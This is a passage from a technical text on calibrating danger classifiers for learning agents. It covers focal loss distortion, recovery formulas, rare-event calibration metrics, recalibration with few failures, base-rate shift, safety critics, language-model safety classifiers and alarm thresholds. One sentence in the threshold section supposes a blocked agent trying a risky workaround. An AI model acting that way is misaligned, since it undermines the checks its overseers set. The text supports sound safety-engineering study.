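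With γ = 2, focal loss is 100 times smaller than cross-entropy for an example whose correct label has a predicted probability of 0.9, and about 1,000 times smaller at 0.968. Below 0.5, it is at most four times smaller. Suppose that partway through training on the million-step log, the classifier predicts a danger probability of 0.01 for the 999,900 safe steps and 0.1 for the 100 dangerous ones.

| | Total loss on safe steps | Total loss on dangerous steps | Share from safe steps |
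|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10,049 | 230 | 98% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.0 | 187 | 0.5% |

The detector's average precision on a standard set of everyday photographs was 31.1 with the best class-weighted cross-entropy and 34.0 with focal loss. Training with plain cross-entropy failed from the usual starting values, but it reached 30.2 when Lin and colleagues made a simpler change and started the network with a score of about 0.01 for every box.

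Focal loss can also include a class weight, α for positives and 1 − α for negatives. α = 0.25 worked best with γ = 2, so each positive counted a third as much as a negative before the focal factor. The positives needed less weight, despite being rare, because the focal factor had already shrunk the loss from so many negatives.

Focal loss has only a small effect on the positives, so it would probably help little with unusual failures, even though it is often described as concentrating on hard examples. In the trained detector, the hardest fifth of the positives accounted for about half of the loss on positives, and raising γ changed this share only slightly. A dangerous step with a score near zero has a focal factor near 1, so it counts about as much as under cross-entropy. For the robot with 90 forward falls and ten backward ones, the forward falls would still dominate.

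### The score that minimises the loss

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is *classification-calibrated*, which means that when the scores minimise the average loss, the label with the highest score is also the most likely one. They also prove that focal loss is not *strictly proper* for any γ above zero. A strictly proper loss, such as cross-entropy, is lowest on average only when the score equals the true probability.

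The size of the gap follows from the same calculation as for cross-entropy. For a large group of steps that look alike, with true danger probability η, the average focal loss is

−η(1 − q)^γ log q − (1 − η)q^γ log(1 − q).

Its derivative is zero when

η × [(1 − q)^γ / q − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) log q] = (1 − η) × [q^γ / (1 − q) − γq^(γ−1) log(1 − q)].

If q is small, the first bracket is roughly 1/q. In the second, log(1 − q) is roughly −q, so the bracket comes to about (γ + 1)q^γ. The condition becomes η/q ≈ (γ + 1)q^γ, and therefore

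q ≈ (η / (γ + 1))^(1/(γ+1)).

With γ = 2 and η = 0.0001, this approximation gives the cube root of 0.0000333, or 0.032. Solving the exact condition numerically gives 0.0335. At that score the first bracket is 34.4 and the second is 0.00344, so their ratio is 10,000 to one, as it should be. Focal loss therefore overstates the danger of an average step in the log by a factor of more than 300, even without class weights or resampling.

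The exaggeration grows with γ. The same step scores 0.007 with γ = 1, 0.074 with γ = 3 and 0.16 with γ = 5. The next table shows how the exaggeration affects the penalty in Intrinsic Fear for γ = 2, with λ = 40 as in the hill game.

| True danger probability η | Score q | Penalty with a calibrated score | Penalty with focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.015 | 0.0004 | 0.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 1.3 |
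| 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.154 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.306 | 4 | 12.2 |

From the first row to the last, the danger rises 10,000-fold but the penalty rises only 20-fold. Focal loss exaggerates the danger about 1,500-fold in the first row but only threefold in the last, so no single λ can restore the right penalties.

This distortion does less harm when the classifier is only used to block actions. In the exact condition, q always rises with η, so the actions stay ranked by their true danger. An engineer who wants to block every action with a true danger above 0.01 can set the threshold on q at 0.154, provided that training has reached the minimum.

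Charoenphakdee and colleagues call the two-class result *underconfidence* because the more likely class always gets a score below its true probability, unless the two classes are equally likely or one is certain. In a danger classifier, the more likely class is nearly always "safe", so underconfidence nearly always means overestimating the probability of danger.

### Recovering the true probability

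Charoenphakdee and colleagues also found a formula that converts the score back. It uses the function

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γv(1 − v)^(γ−1) log v,

which is the factor by which focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient of an example whose correct label has probability v. With h(v) = v / φ(v), the true probability is

η = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q)).

For the average step, h(0.0335) is 0.029 and h(0.9665) is about 290, which gives η = 0.0001. The recovery formula has no parameters to fit, so it needs no extra failures. If training also used a class weight, the engineer applies the recovery formula first and then the odds correction. For example, the weight of one third that Lin and colleagues preferred would lower the average step's score from 0.034 to 0.023. The recovery formula would turn 0.023 into 0.000033, and the odds correction would triple that to 0.0001.

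For small scores q and γ = 2, the recovered probability is roughly 3q³, so relative errors in the score become larger in the probability. A score that is 26% too high doubles the recovered probability, and a score that is double what it should be multiplies it by about eight.

A common alternative is *temperature scaling*, which divides every log-odds by a number T fitted on held-out data. In a simulation with three classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that temperature scaling left a large gap between the scores and the true probabilities, while their formula almost closed it. Temperature scaling looks better with two classes. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (Shah, Cardone and Dytso, 2026) proves bounds which imply that the true log-odds are always between γ and γ + 1 times the log-odds of the score. At γ = 2, the factor stays close to 2.7 throughout the table. Multiplying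 the log-odds by 2.7 turns a score of 0.0335 into 0.00011, an error of 14%.

### One output per failure type

A danger classifier may have to say which kind of failure is coming, with one output for each type and one for "safe". If the outputs must add up to 1, focal loss can behave differently. A result of Shah and colleagues can be written as

score = true probability × φ(score) / A,

where A is a single number, the same for every outcome of that step, which makes the scores add up to 1. For a very small score, φ is close to 1, so the score is roughly the true probability divided by A. It is too high if A is below 1 and too low if A is above 1.

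Shah and colleagues show that focal loss lowers the largest probabilities and raises those in the middle. It also lowers the very smallest when A is above 1, an effect they call *over-suppression*. They prove that this never happens with two outcomes, where the smaller probability always rises. With three outcomes, they found no case of it in extensive simulations but have no complete proof that it can't happen. With four, they give an example in which γ is 0.2 and the true probabilities are 1/51, 10/51, 20/51 and 20/51. Focal loss lowers the smallest of these from 0.0196 to 0.0195.

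That is a tiny change, and they call the effect "typically muted". For a given number of outcomes, it disappears once γ is large enough. It also occurs only on steps where several outcomes are plausible. On an ordinary step, "safe" is almost certain and A is far below 1 (about 0.003 for the average step at γ = 2), so focal loss exaggerates the probability of every failure type. A cannot exceed the largest value of φ, which is 1.22 at γ = 2, so over-suppression can lower a very small probability by at most about 18%.

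The larger problem is that A changes from step to step. Suppose one step has a 0.0001 chance of fire, with all the remaining probability on "safe". Another has a 0.001 chance of fire, with the rest split equally among ten other outcomes. With γ = 2, "fire" scores 0.034 on the first step and about 0.0008 on the second, roughly 40 times lower even though fire is ten times as likely. When there are more than two outcomes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues' guarantee covers only the order of outcomes within a step, not the order of steps. An alarm threshold on the fire output would therefore flag the less dangerous step first.

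Giving each failure type its own yes-or-no output, as Lin and colleagues do for object types, avoids this. Every output is then a two-class problem, so focal loss always raises small probabilities and keeps the steps in the same order. But the overestimates add up across outputs. If ten failure types each have a true probability of 0.00001, each output gives 0.015, and the ten sum to 0.15 when the true total is 0.0001.

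### Why focal loss can still improve calibration

These results seem to contradict *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020), which recommends focal loss as a way to get better probabilities. The paper measures the expected calibration error of the predicted class, using 15 score ranges. Focal loss with γ = 3 cut this calibration error for a standard image network from 4.4% to 1.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 17.5% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

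Their explanation starts from overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, cross-entropy keeps enlarging its parameters, as it does on any separable data. The network then becomes more confident on new images too, including those it gets wrong. Under focal loss, the factor φ falls below 1 once the predicted probability of the correct class passes a threshold (about 0.4 for γ = 1), so the parameters grow more slowly.

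Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that focal loss is not proper in general, but argue that this does no harm when every label is 0 or 1, because the loss is then lowest when the scores are also 0 or 1. The argument works for a network that can fit each training example separately, but fails for steps that look alike and have different outcomes.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues reconcile the two findings by pointing out that overfitting makes scores too extreme and focal loss makes them too moderate, so at some γ the two errors may cancel. Their experiments fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network, rising to 3 when the 110-layer network was trained on only a tenth of the images. Across 30 further data sets, focal loss was worse calibrated than cross-entropy on most, and the recovery formula brought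 its calibration to about the level of cross-entropy. But on CIFAR-10, applying the formula to the 110-layer network made calibration worse, because it removed the moderation that had been offsetting the overfitting.

Results on the only two-class task in Mukhoti and colleagues' paper, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, also suggest that focal loss makes predictions underconfident. Before temperature scaling, the calibration error was 7.4% with cross-entropy, 16.1% with focal loss at γ = 3, and 9.2% with a version of focal loss that varies γ between 3 and 5. The best temperature for the γ = 3 model was 0.5, which doubles the log-odds. If the model had reached the minimum of the focal loss, the log-odds would have needed to be multiplied by about 3.6, so overfitting had apparently undone part of the effect.

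*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) compares focal loss with *inverse focal loss*, which replaces the factor (1 − p)^γ with (1 + p)^γ and so gives more weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Other researchers had reported that each improves calibration, which is odd because the two weight examples in opposite ways. In ten comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, focal loss had a lower calibration error than cross-entropy in four, and inverse focal loss in none. The fitted temperatures were between 0.7 and 0.9 for focal loss, which indicates that its scores were too moderate, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for inverse focal loss, which indicates overconfidence. The paper's text, however, describes focal loss as tending to be overconfident.

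The temperatures also suggest why focal loss did so much worse on CIFAR-10 here than in the earlier study. Mukhoti and colleagues' cross-entropy networks needed temperatures of 2.2 to 2.8 on these images, which indicates severe overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, and their cross-entropy networks needed only 1.0 to 1.2. Focal loss had less overconfidence to correct in these networks, so it overcorrected. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Mukhoti and colleagues also compared networks stopped early, using three different criteria, and focal loss still did better.

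### Why image benchmarks do not settle the question

Each class makes up a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, and these studies measure calibration error only for the class that the network ranks first. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that less likely outcomes can also matter in safety-critical uses because they may have severe consequences. On the million-step log, the first-ranked class is nearly always "safe". A classifier that gives every step a danger score of 0.0335 is 96.65% confident of safety and right 99.99% of the time. Its score is 335 times the actual rate of danger, yet its calibration error is only 3.3%, about the same as that of the cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10.

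Shah and colleagues tested the theory by training a small network with γ = 1 to recognise the handwritten digit 1, which made up 11% of the images. The network's only inputs were two coarse measures of brightness with four levels each, so thousands of images had identical inputs and the network could not memorise them. Its scores came within 0.017 of the predicted minimum. This is good evidence that the theory correctly describes how focal loss distorts scores when examples overlap, but an error of 0.017 would be 170 times the log's base rate.

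A danger classifier probably faces both situations at once. Many of its hundreds of thousands of uneventful steps look alike, and focal loss should push their scores up towards the values in the table. Its 100 dangerous steps are few enough for a large network to memorise, which can leave the network far too confident that a new kind of failure is safe. The recovery formula corrects only the first error. If a step's true danger is 0.03 and overfitting exactly offsets the focal loss, the score is already right, and the formula would lower it to about 0.00007. As with class weights, telling which case applies requires data with the natural mix of steps.

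## What calibration means when danger is very rare

A classifier can be calibrated in one sense and not in another. Suppose the robot in the million-step log spends 990,000 steps on open floor and 10,000 near an obstacle. The true probability of danger at each step is 0.00001 on open floor and 0.009 near an obstacle, so the log contains about ten dangerous steps on open floor and 90 near an obstacle.

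- *Calibration on average* means that the mean score equals the base rate.
- *Calibration at each score* means that, for every q, a share q of the steps scored q is dangerous.
- *Calibration within subgroups* means that this also holds separately in each group of interest, such as wet floors and dry floors.
- *Ranking* is a different ability. It means only that more dangerous steps get higher scores.

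| Classifier | Score on open floor | Score near obstacles | Calibrated on average | Calibrated at each score | Ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compressed | 0.00005 | 0.00505 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Balanced weights | 0.09 | 0.99 | No | No | Yes |
| Exact | 0.00001 | 0.009 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The constant classifier is calibrated because its single score matches the actual rate of danger, but it is useless as a warning because it gives every step that same score. The classifier with balanced weights ranks the steps perfectly but overstates the danger on open floor by a factor of about 9,000.

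Even the exact classifier can be wrong within subgroups. Suppose half of the obstacle steps are on wet floor, with a danger of 0.0175, and half are on dry floor, with a danger of 0.0005. The average is still 0.009, so a classifier that cannot detect water understates the danger on wet floor by about half and overstates it 18-fold on dry floor. An ordinary calibration plot does not show this. Lane describes a *grouping diagram* that splits the cases at each score into two groups whose failure rates differ as much as possible, but drawing one requires the features as well as the scores.

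The strictest standard is calibration for every combination of features. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues conclude in a 2016 abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* that this "occurs only in utopia". *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* uses a weaker definition, calibration at each score.

### Why the usual measures go blind

Expected calibration error and the Brier score both measure absolute gaps between scores and outcomes. When danger is rare, these gaps are all tiny. The table compares four classifiers, each of which gives the same score to every step in the log.

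| Score given to every step | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Total log loss | Observed / expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000100000 | infinite | 100 / 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.000099998 | 1,161 | 10 |
| 0.0001 (correct) | 0 | 0.000099990 | 1,021 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.000100800 | 1,691 | 0.1 |

A classifier that always gives danger a probability of zero has a calibration error of 0.0001, which most papers would round to zero. A classifier whose scores are ten times too low has a Brier score only eight billionths worse than one with correct scores. Chance alone changes the Brier score by about 0.00001 from one such log to the next, which is over a thousand times that difference.

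The way researchers group the scores makes this worse. Expected calibration error usually divides the scores into ten equal ranges, so every score below 0.1 falls into the first range. If all the scores are that low, the measure reduces to the gap between the mean score and the base rate, which is zero for the compressed classifier. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) instead uses groups with equal numbers of cases. With ten such groups, the compressed classifier's calibration error is 0.00007, which still looks negligible.

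### Measures of relative error

*Log loss* is the cross-entropy loss computed on test data. It penalises a tenfold underestimate heavily, and it becomes infinite if even one failure was given a score of exactly zero. But it depends on ranking as well as calibration. On the robot's log, the compressed classifier has a lower total log loss than the constant one (674 against 1,021), although only the constant one is calibrated at each score. Log loss is therefore most useful for comparing one classifier's scores before and after a correction.

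The ratio of observed failures to expected failures (the sum of the scores) is easier to interpret. A ratio of 10 means that failures are ten times as common as the scores imply. The ratio for a whole log tests only average calibration, so an engineer should also compute it within ranges of the score. The compressed classifier's ratio is 1 overall, but 0.2 on open floor and 1.8 near obstacles.

The ratio is misleading if failures make up a larger share of the test set than of the full data. Suppose a classifier gives every step the same score, equal to the true rate of dangerous steps, and an engineer tests it on all 100 dangerous steps but only 1% of the safe ones. The scores add up to about one expected failure, but the test set contains 100, so the classifier seems to underestimate danger a hundredfold. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*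 recommends weighting the sampled cases back to their share of the full data, so each sampled safe step here would count 100 times.

The calibration intercept and slope from the medical studies also measure relative error. Scores that are ten times too low give an intercept of about +2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. The compressed classifier has an intercept of zero and a slope of about 1.5. *Calibration*, a guide to checking medical risk models, explains that a slope above 1 means the scores are too moderate. The slope therefore reveals an error that can't be seen from average calibration alone.

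A single slope can still hide opposite errors in different groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) studied a training method that makes a classifier's internal features look alike across groups. On one data set, the slope for the group with fewer positives fell from 0.96 to 0.06. For the groups with more positives, the slopes ranged from 1.34 to 1.84 across data sets.

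The calibration slope is also imprecise when there are few positives. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* tested a model on 160 women, 23 of whom developed the condition. The slope was 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 1.09. The intercept was −1.83, which would normally mean that scores are too high, although it is described in the paper as underestimation. The Brier score was 0.250, the same as a constant score of 0.5 would get. Balancing the classes in training would have produced an intercept of about −1.8.

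A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency of danger against the mean score in each group of steps. On ordinary axes, nearly every step in the log would fall in the bottom left corner. Logarithmic axes spread the scores out and put a tenfold error at the same distance from the diagonal whether the score is 0.0001 or 0.01. Lane advises placing each point at the mean score of its group rather than at the middle of the range. This matters a great deal here because the middle of the range from 0 to 0.1 is 500 times the base rate. A group without failures can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, but the engineer can draw an upper limit on its failure rate. If the group has 200,000 steps, that rate is below about 3/200,000, or 0.000015, with 95% confidence.

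### How many failures a check needs

The precision of an observed failure rate depends on the number of failures k, because the standard error of its logarithm is about 1/√k. To estimate the rate within a factor of two with 95% confidence, an engineer needs

1.96 / √k = log 2, so k ≈ 8.

At a rate of 0.0001, eight failures take about 80,000 steps.

| Precision wanted | Failures needed | Steps scored 0.0001 | Steps scored 0.00001 |
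|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 2 | 8 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.5 | 23 | 230,000 | 2.3 million |
| Within a factor of 1.2 | 116 | 1.2 million | 12 million |

The formula slightly understates the uncertainty when counts are small. If an engineer observes eight failures, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from 3.5 to 15.8.

These figures assume that failures are independent. If the log's 100 dangerous steps come from only five crashes, recording eight crashes takes 1.6 million steps instead of 80,000. Each point on a reliability diagram must also meet the requirement separately, and failures are scarcest where the scores are lowest. In the robot's log, 99% of all steps are on open floor, but only ten of the 100 dangerous steps are.

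Medical statisticians recommend using more events. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes, drawn repeatedly from a large data set. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to have more than 250. At the log's base rate, collecting 100 to 250 events would take between 1 million and 2.5 million steps.

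A calibrated classifier can easily look miscalibrated in a small sample. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model for patients with covid-19, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, and the calibration curves varied considerably between tests. An engineer can run a similar simulation on an agent's log by treating each score as the true probability of danger and repeatedly drawing random outcomes. If the real calibration error is no larger than most of the simulated ones, the log contains no evidence of miscalibration, though it may be too small to reveal any.

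### Recalibrating with 10 to 50 failures

Lyu and colleagues showed that training can push the scores of the rare examples in the training data far above those of new rare examples, so recalibration must use failures that were not in the training data. The table shows what a few held-out, independent failures can support.

| Method | Numbers fitted | With 10 failures | With 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
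| Intercept shift | 1 | Overall level known within a factor of 1.9 | Within a factor of 1.3 |
| Platt scaling on the logit | 2 | Very low scores typically off by a factor of 9 | By a factor of 2.7 |
| Isotonic regression | Up to 11 or 51 levels | About 9% of new failures get a probability of zero | About 2% |
| Bayesian shrinkage, five groups | 5, tied together by a prior | Data count for about 30% | Data count for about 70% |

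An *intercept shift* adds the same number to the logit of every score. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chooses the number that makes the mean corrected score equal the observed rate in a labelled pilot sample. This is the most stable method, but it assumes that the odds implied by every score are off by the same factor. It would not change the compressed classifier, whose mean score is already right.

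Platt scaling on the logit fits the intercept and slope together. It is most accurate near the scores that failures typically get, and the error grows with distance from them. The variance of a recalibrated logit is roughly

1/n₁ + d² / (n₁s²),

where n₁ is the number of failures, s is the standard deviation of their logits and d is the distance from their mean. Suppose the failures have a mean score of 0.018 on the logit scale and s = 1. For an uneventful step with a score of 0.000017, d is 7, which gives the errors in the table. Like any logistic regression, the fit breaks down if every failure scores above every safe step.

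Temperature scaling fits a slope but no intercept, so it never changes a score of 0.5. If training with balanced class weights has led a classifier to give an average step that score, temperature scaling cannot correct it.

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it gives a probability of exactly zero to every step that scores below the lowest held-out failure. With n₁ held-out failures, the chance that the next failure scores lower than all of them is 1/(n₁ + 1). Later corrections for the base rate can't change a zero, because they only multiply the odds. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes this problem for classifiers that give the right answer a probability of zero. A single failure gets a probability of 1 if it has the highest score in the sample.

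Bayesian shrinkage combines the data with a prior belief that the existing scores are roughly right. Suppose an engineer divides the steps into groups by score. In each group, the correction factor is

(observed failures + m) / (expected failures + m),

where m sets the strength of the prior. If the classifier expects two failures in a group and none occur, the raw ratio would cut the scores to zero. With m = 5, the factor is 5/7, or 0.71. The price is a slow response to real errors. If the classifier expects 0.5 failures and three occur, the raw ratio is 6, but the shrunken one is only about 1.5. Shrinkage therefore suits groups of steps where the classifier already has a good record, and is risky for a kind of danger that it has never learned.

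With ten failures, an engineer can usually justify only an intercept shift or strong shrinkage. Fifty can justify fitting a slope as well, if the failures are separate.

### When the agent changes its own base rate

An agent that learns to avoid danger makes danger rarer. In *Pong*, for example, the rate fell from one in 166 to one in 100,000. The odds correction can adjust scores to a new base rate, but whether it is appropriate depends on what the agent has learned. The table shows three ways the failures of the robot in the earlier example could fall by about nine tenths.

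| What the robot has learned | Danger on open floor | Danger near obstacles | Steps near obstacles per million | Failures per million | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 10,000 | 100 | None |
| To keep away from obstacles | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 100 | 11 | None |
| To move more carefully everywhere | 0.000001 | 0.0009 | 10,000 | 10 | Divide all odds by 10 |
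| To pass obstacles safely | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 10,000 | 11 | Relearn from new labels |

When the robot merely keeps away from obstacles, each situation is as dangerous as before, so a classifier with exact scores stays exact. Dividing its odds by nine would make every score too low.

The odds correction is right when the robot becomes more careful everywhere. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts whether an infection will resist antibiotics, uses the same correction to move a model to a new hospital. It assumes that the positives and the negatives each look the same at the new hospital as at the old one. For the robot, the same assumption means that nine tenths of the remaining failures still happen near obstacles.

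The hardest case is a robot that has learned to pass obstacles safely but slips on open floor as often as before. Dividing all the odds by nine makes the scores about nine times too low on open floor and eleven times too high near obstacles. The mean score is still correct, so the overall ratio of observed to expected failures stays at 1 and doesn't reveal these errors. This case is probably common, because an agent learns most quickly about the dangers it meets most often.

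*Available Guardrails* (2026) compared the two kinds of change in classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant and abstain when unsure. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of the total, reweighting by the known change kept 93.5% of accepted answers correct, and the classifiers still answered 46% of requests. When the change was estimated rather than known, 87% of accepted answers were correct. When the researchers turned 5% of confident correct answers into errors, reweighting no longer applied, but recalibrating on new labels kept 91% of accepted answers correct. When they turned 10% into errors, the method could not certify a safe threshold in any run, even with new labels.

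The new base rate is also hard to estimate when failures take time to appear. A standard method averages the scores of unlabelled steps to estimate the base rate, corrects the scores to that rate and repeats until the estimate settles. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* found in simulations that the estimate got worse as calibration worsened, especially when the scores were too moderate. Focal loss produces such scores. Correcting with the estimate was still much better than leaving the base rate unchanged.

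### Calibration in safety critics

Robotics researchers often describe a safety critic's output as a probability, but they seldom check it against observed frequencies. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses data with more than 10,000 safe examples per failure. Its system filters out steps that look clearly safe and sets their danger to zero, trains a classifier on the rest with balanced sampling and focal loss, and then fine-tunes it with Q-learning. The paper evaluates the system with ROC and precision-recall curves, which measure only how well it ranks steps by danger.

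Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, set out to build a critic with a direct link to the true probability of safety. Their method rests on how the chance of survival declines. For a fixed policy, the probability of reaching step t without a failure from state x is approximately

c × φ(x) × γᵗ

when t is large. Here c is a constant, γ is the same for every state, and φ(x) is higher in safer states. A neural network learns φ and γ by requiring that the average of φ at the next step, counting a failure as zero, equals γ times its current value. The action-level version of φ then guides the agent's choices.

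The quantity 1 − γ is the long-run failure rate per step, so an engineer could check γ by counting failures. But the method learns γ with a squared-error loss, which barely separates 0.999 from 0.9999 because they differ by only 0.0009, even though the first implies a failure rate ten times higher. The function φ has no fixed scale, and training sets its maximum to 1 by convention. Its values therefore rank states and give the ratios of their long-run chances of survival, but not the probability of a failure soon.

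The main experiments test how well the critic guides behaviour. In one, a robot arm poured almonds into a pan after training on 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step it generated 50 candidate actions and ranked them by the critic's safety score. The arm did best when it took the tenth-ranked action, and worse when it took the top-ranked one. Jang and colleagues explain that the highest scores often belong to actions unlike any in the data, which suggests that these scores are the least trustworthy. They also acknowledge that the critic can overestimate safety early in training.

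Ju and colleagues write that replaying old failures from a separate buffer helps to "maintain calibration" in their four-legged robot's critic, but they do not measure calibration. The scores are unlikely to match real frequencies, because 80% of the states in each training batch are unsafe. At a base rate of one in 10,000, this would multiply the odds of danger by about 40,000, although the lower weight on states further from a failure would offset a little of that. The system also trains five critics and bases its estimate on the most pessimistic 40% of them, which raises the predicted danger further.

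Making a score pessimistic doesn't make it a reliable upper limit, though pessimism may be sensible for a blocker. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the highest predicted cost from an ensemble and found that real transitions still violated the intended bound.

Ju and colleagues report error rates for their critic and for SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor. On flat ground, their critic missed 8% of unsafe episodes and SafeFall missed 17%. On uneven ground, which neither had seen in training, their critic missed 18% and SafeFall missed 25%. Their critic raised false alarms in 6% to 7% of safe episodes, compared with 1% to 2% for SafeFall. The paper also reports accuracies of about 60% for both. Error rates this low would give a higher accuracy, so the measures must use different definitions. The critic's miss rate more than doubled on uneven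 ground, which suggests that the same score meant more danger there.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) directly measures the calibration of models that predict the chance that a robot steering by camera images will stay safe. Before recalibration, the models were typically too confident in whichever outcome they rated more likely. Recalibration consistently lowered the calibration error, even for predictions far ahead. The recalibration method that worked best for a simulated racing car was isotonic regression.

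### Calibration in language-model safety classifiers

Language models now often act as danger classifiers for text, and in 2026 several studies measured how well their scores match outcomes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated safety models on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Among the five ranked models, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest error, 0.368, and missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones.

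All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision. Hu concludes that engineers can get calibrated thresholds this way, but the thresholds hold only for a similar mix of items. On a test set where half the items are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means that nine in ten items with that score are harmful. If only one item in 10,000 is harmful, adjusting the odds for that base rate lowers the score to about 0.0009.

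Hu also reports calibration error separately for harmful items (0.31 for OLMo-2-7B) and harmless ones (0.06). These figures show which kind of mistake a model makes, but they are not evidence of miscalibration. If one step in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that gives every step a danger score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated. Yet its calibration error on the dangerous steps alone is 0.9999, because it gives each of them a 99.99% chance of being safe.

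*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, a safety model that compares how likely a text would be if it were harmful with how likely it would be if it were safe. LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error on held-out benchmarks was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better. LLaDA-Guard converts these two likelihoods into a probability by assuming that harmful and safe texts are equally common, so its scores also need the odds correction when danger is rare.

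*ProbGuard* (2026) trains a model to estimate risk from the opening of a response. It measures calibration against a risk estimate derived from language models' output distributions, so a good result is meaningful only if that estimate is accurate. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), language models predicted whether an agent would fail at its task. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by 44% for one model and 58% for another, but made little difference to a third that was already close to calibrated.

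Calibration is harder to maintain on unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a safety classifier's decision was correct and tested them on 13 data sets held out from training. The best combination had an average calibration error of 0.206.

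## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring the false-negative rate

A blocker needs a threshold, whether or not its scores are calibrated. If an engineer can put a price on each kind of error, the best threshold follows from the prices. Let c_miss be the cost of allowing a dangerous action and c_false the cost of stopping a safe one. For an action with true danger probability η, allowing it costs η × c_miss on average. Raising an alarm costs (1 − η) × c_false, assuming that the alarm prevents the catastrophe. The alarm is cheaper when

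η > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001.

### When the threshold equals the base rate

A threshold of 0.0001 is also the base rate of the million-step log, where scores are hardest to check. For the robot whose true danger is 0.00001 on open floor and 0.009 near obstacles, the table shows what happens at this threshold if the scores are right, too high or too low.

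| Scores | Where the alarm sounds | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Near obstacles | 10 | 9,910 | 109,910 |
| 20 times too high | Everywhere | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 |
| 100 times too low | Nowhere | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

With either error, the results are about as bad as with no classifier. Errors of this size are easy to make, because balanced class weights and focal loss inflate low scores by even more. The threshold has to rise to match.

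The cost rule also ignores what the agent does after a block. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of safety checks for agents that use software tools, adds a term Γ for the extra future cost of blocking compared with allowing. The rule then becomes

block if η ≥ (c_false + Γ) / (c_false + c_miss).

If a blocked agent tends to try a risky workaround, and this adds as much expected harm to each block as nine false alarms, the threshold rises from 0.0001 to 0.001. Such side effects do occur. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a checker, five attacks on the agent succeeded only with the checker, though 34 succeeded only without it.

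### Matching the number of alarms to the number of failures

An engineer who cannot price a catastrophe may try to get the threshold from the data. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, did this for agents that train in a simulator lacking some feature of the real world. A *blind spot* is a state in which the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. Their method has three steps:

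1. An overseer corrects the agent or demonstrates the task. An algorithm estimates how noisy the resulting labels are and combines them into one label per state.
2. The method sets aside 30% of the labelled states, oversamples the blind spots in the rest until the classes balance, and trains a random forest.
3. It picks the threshold at which the share of held-out states flagged equals the share of blind spots in the training data.

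The paper calls its last step calibration, but that step only moves the threshold and leaves the scores inflated. Like the rule in *VAE-Inf*, the method would raise about 100 alarms on the million-step log, whereas the cost rule above would raise 9,910 false alarms to catch 90 dangerous steps.

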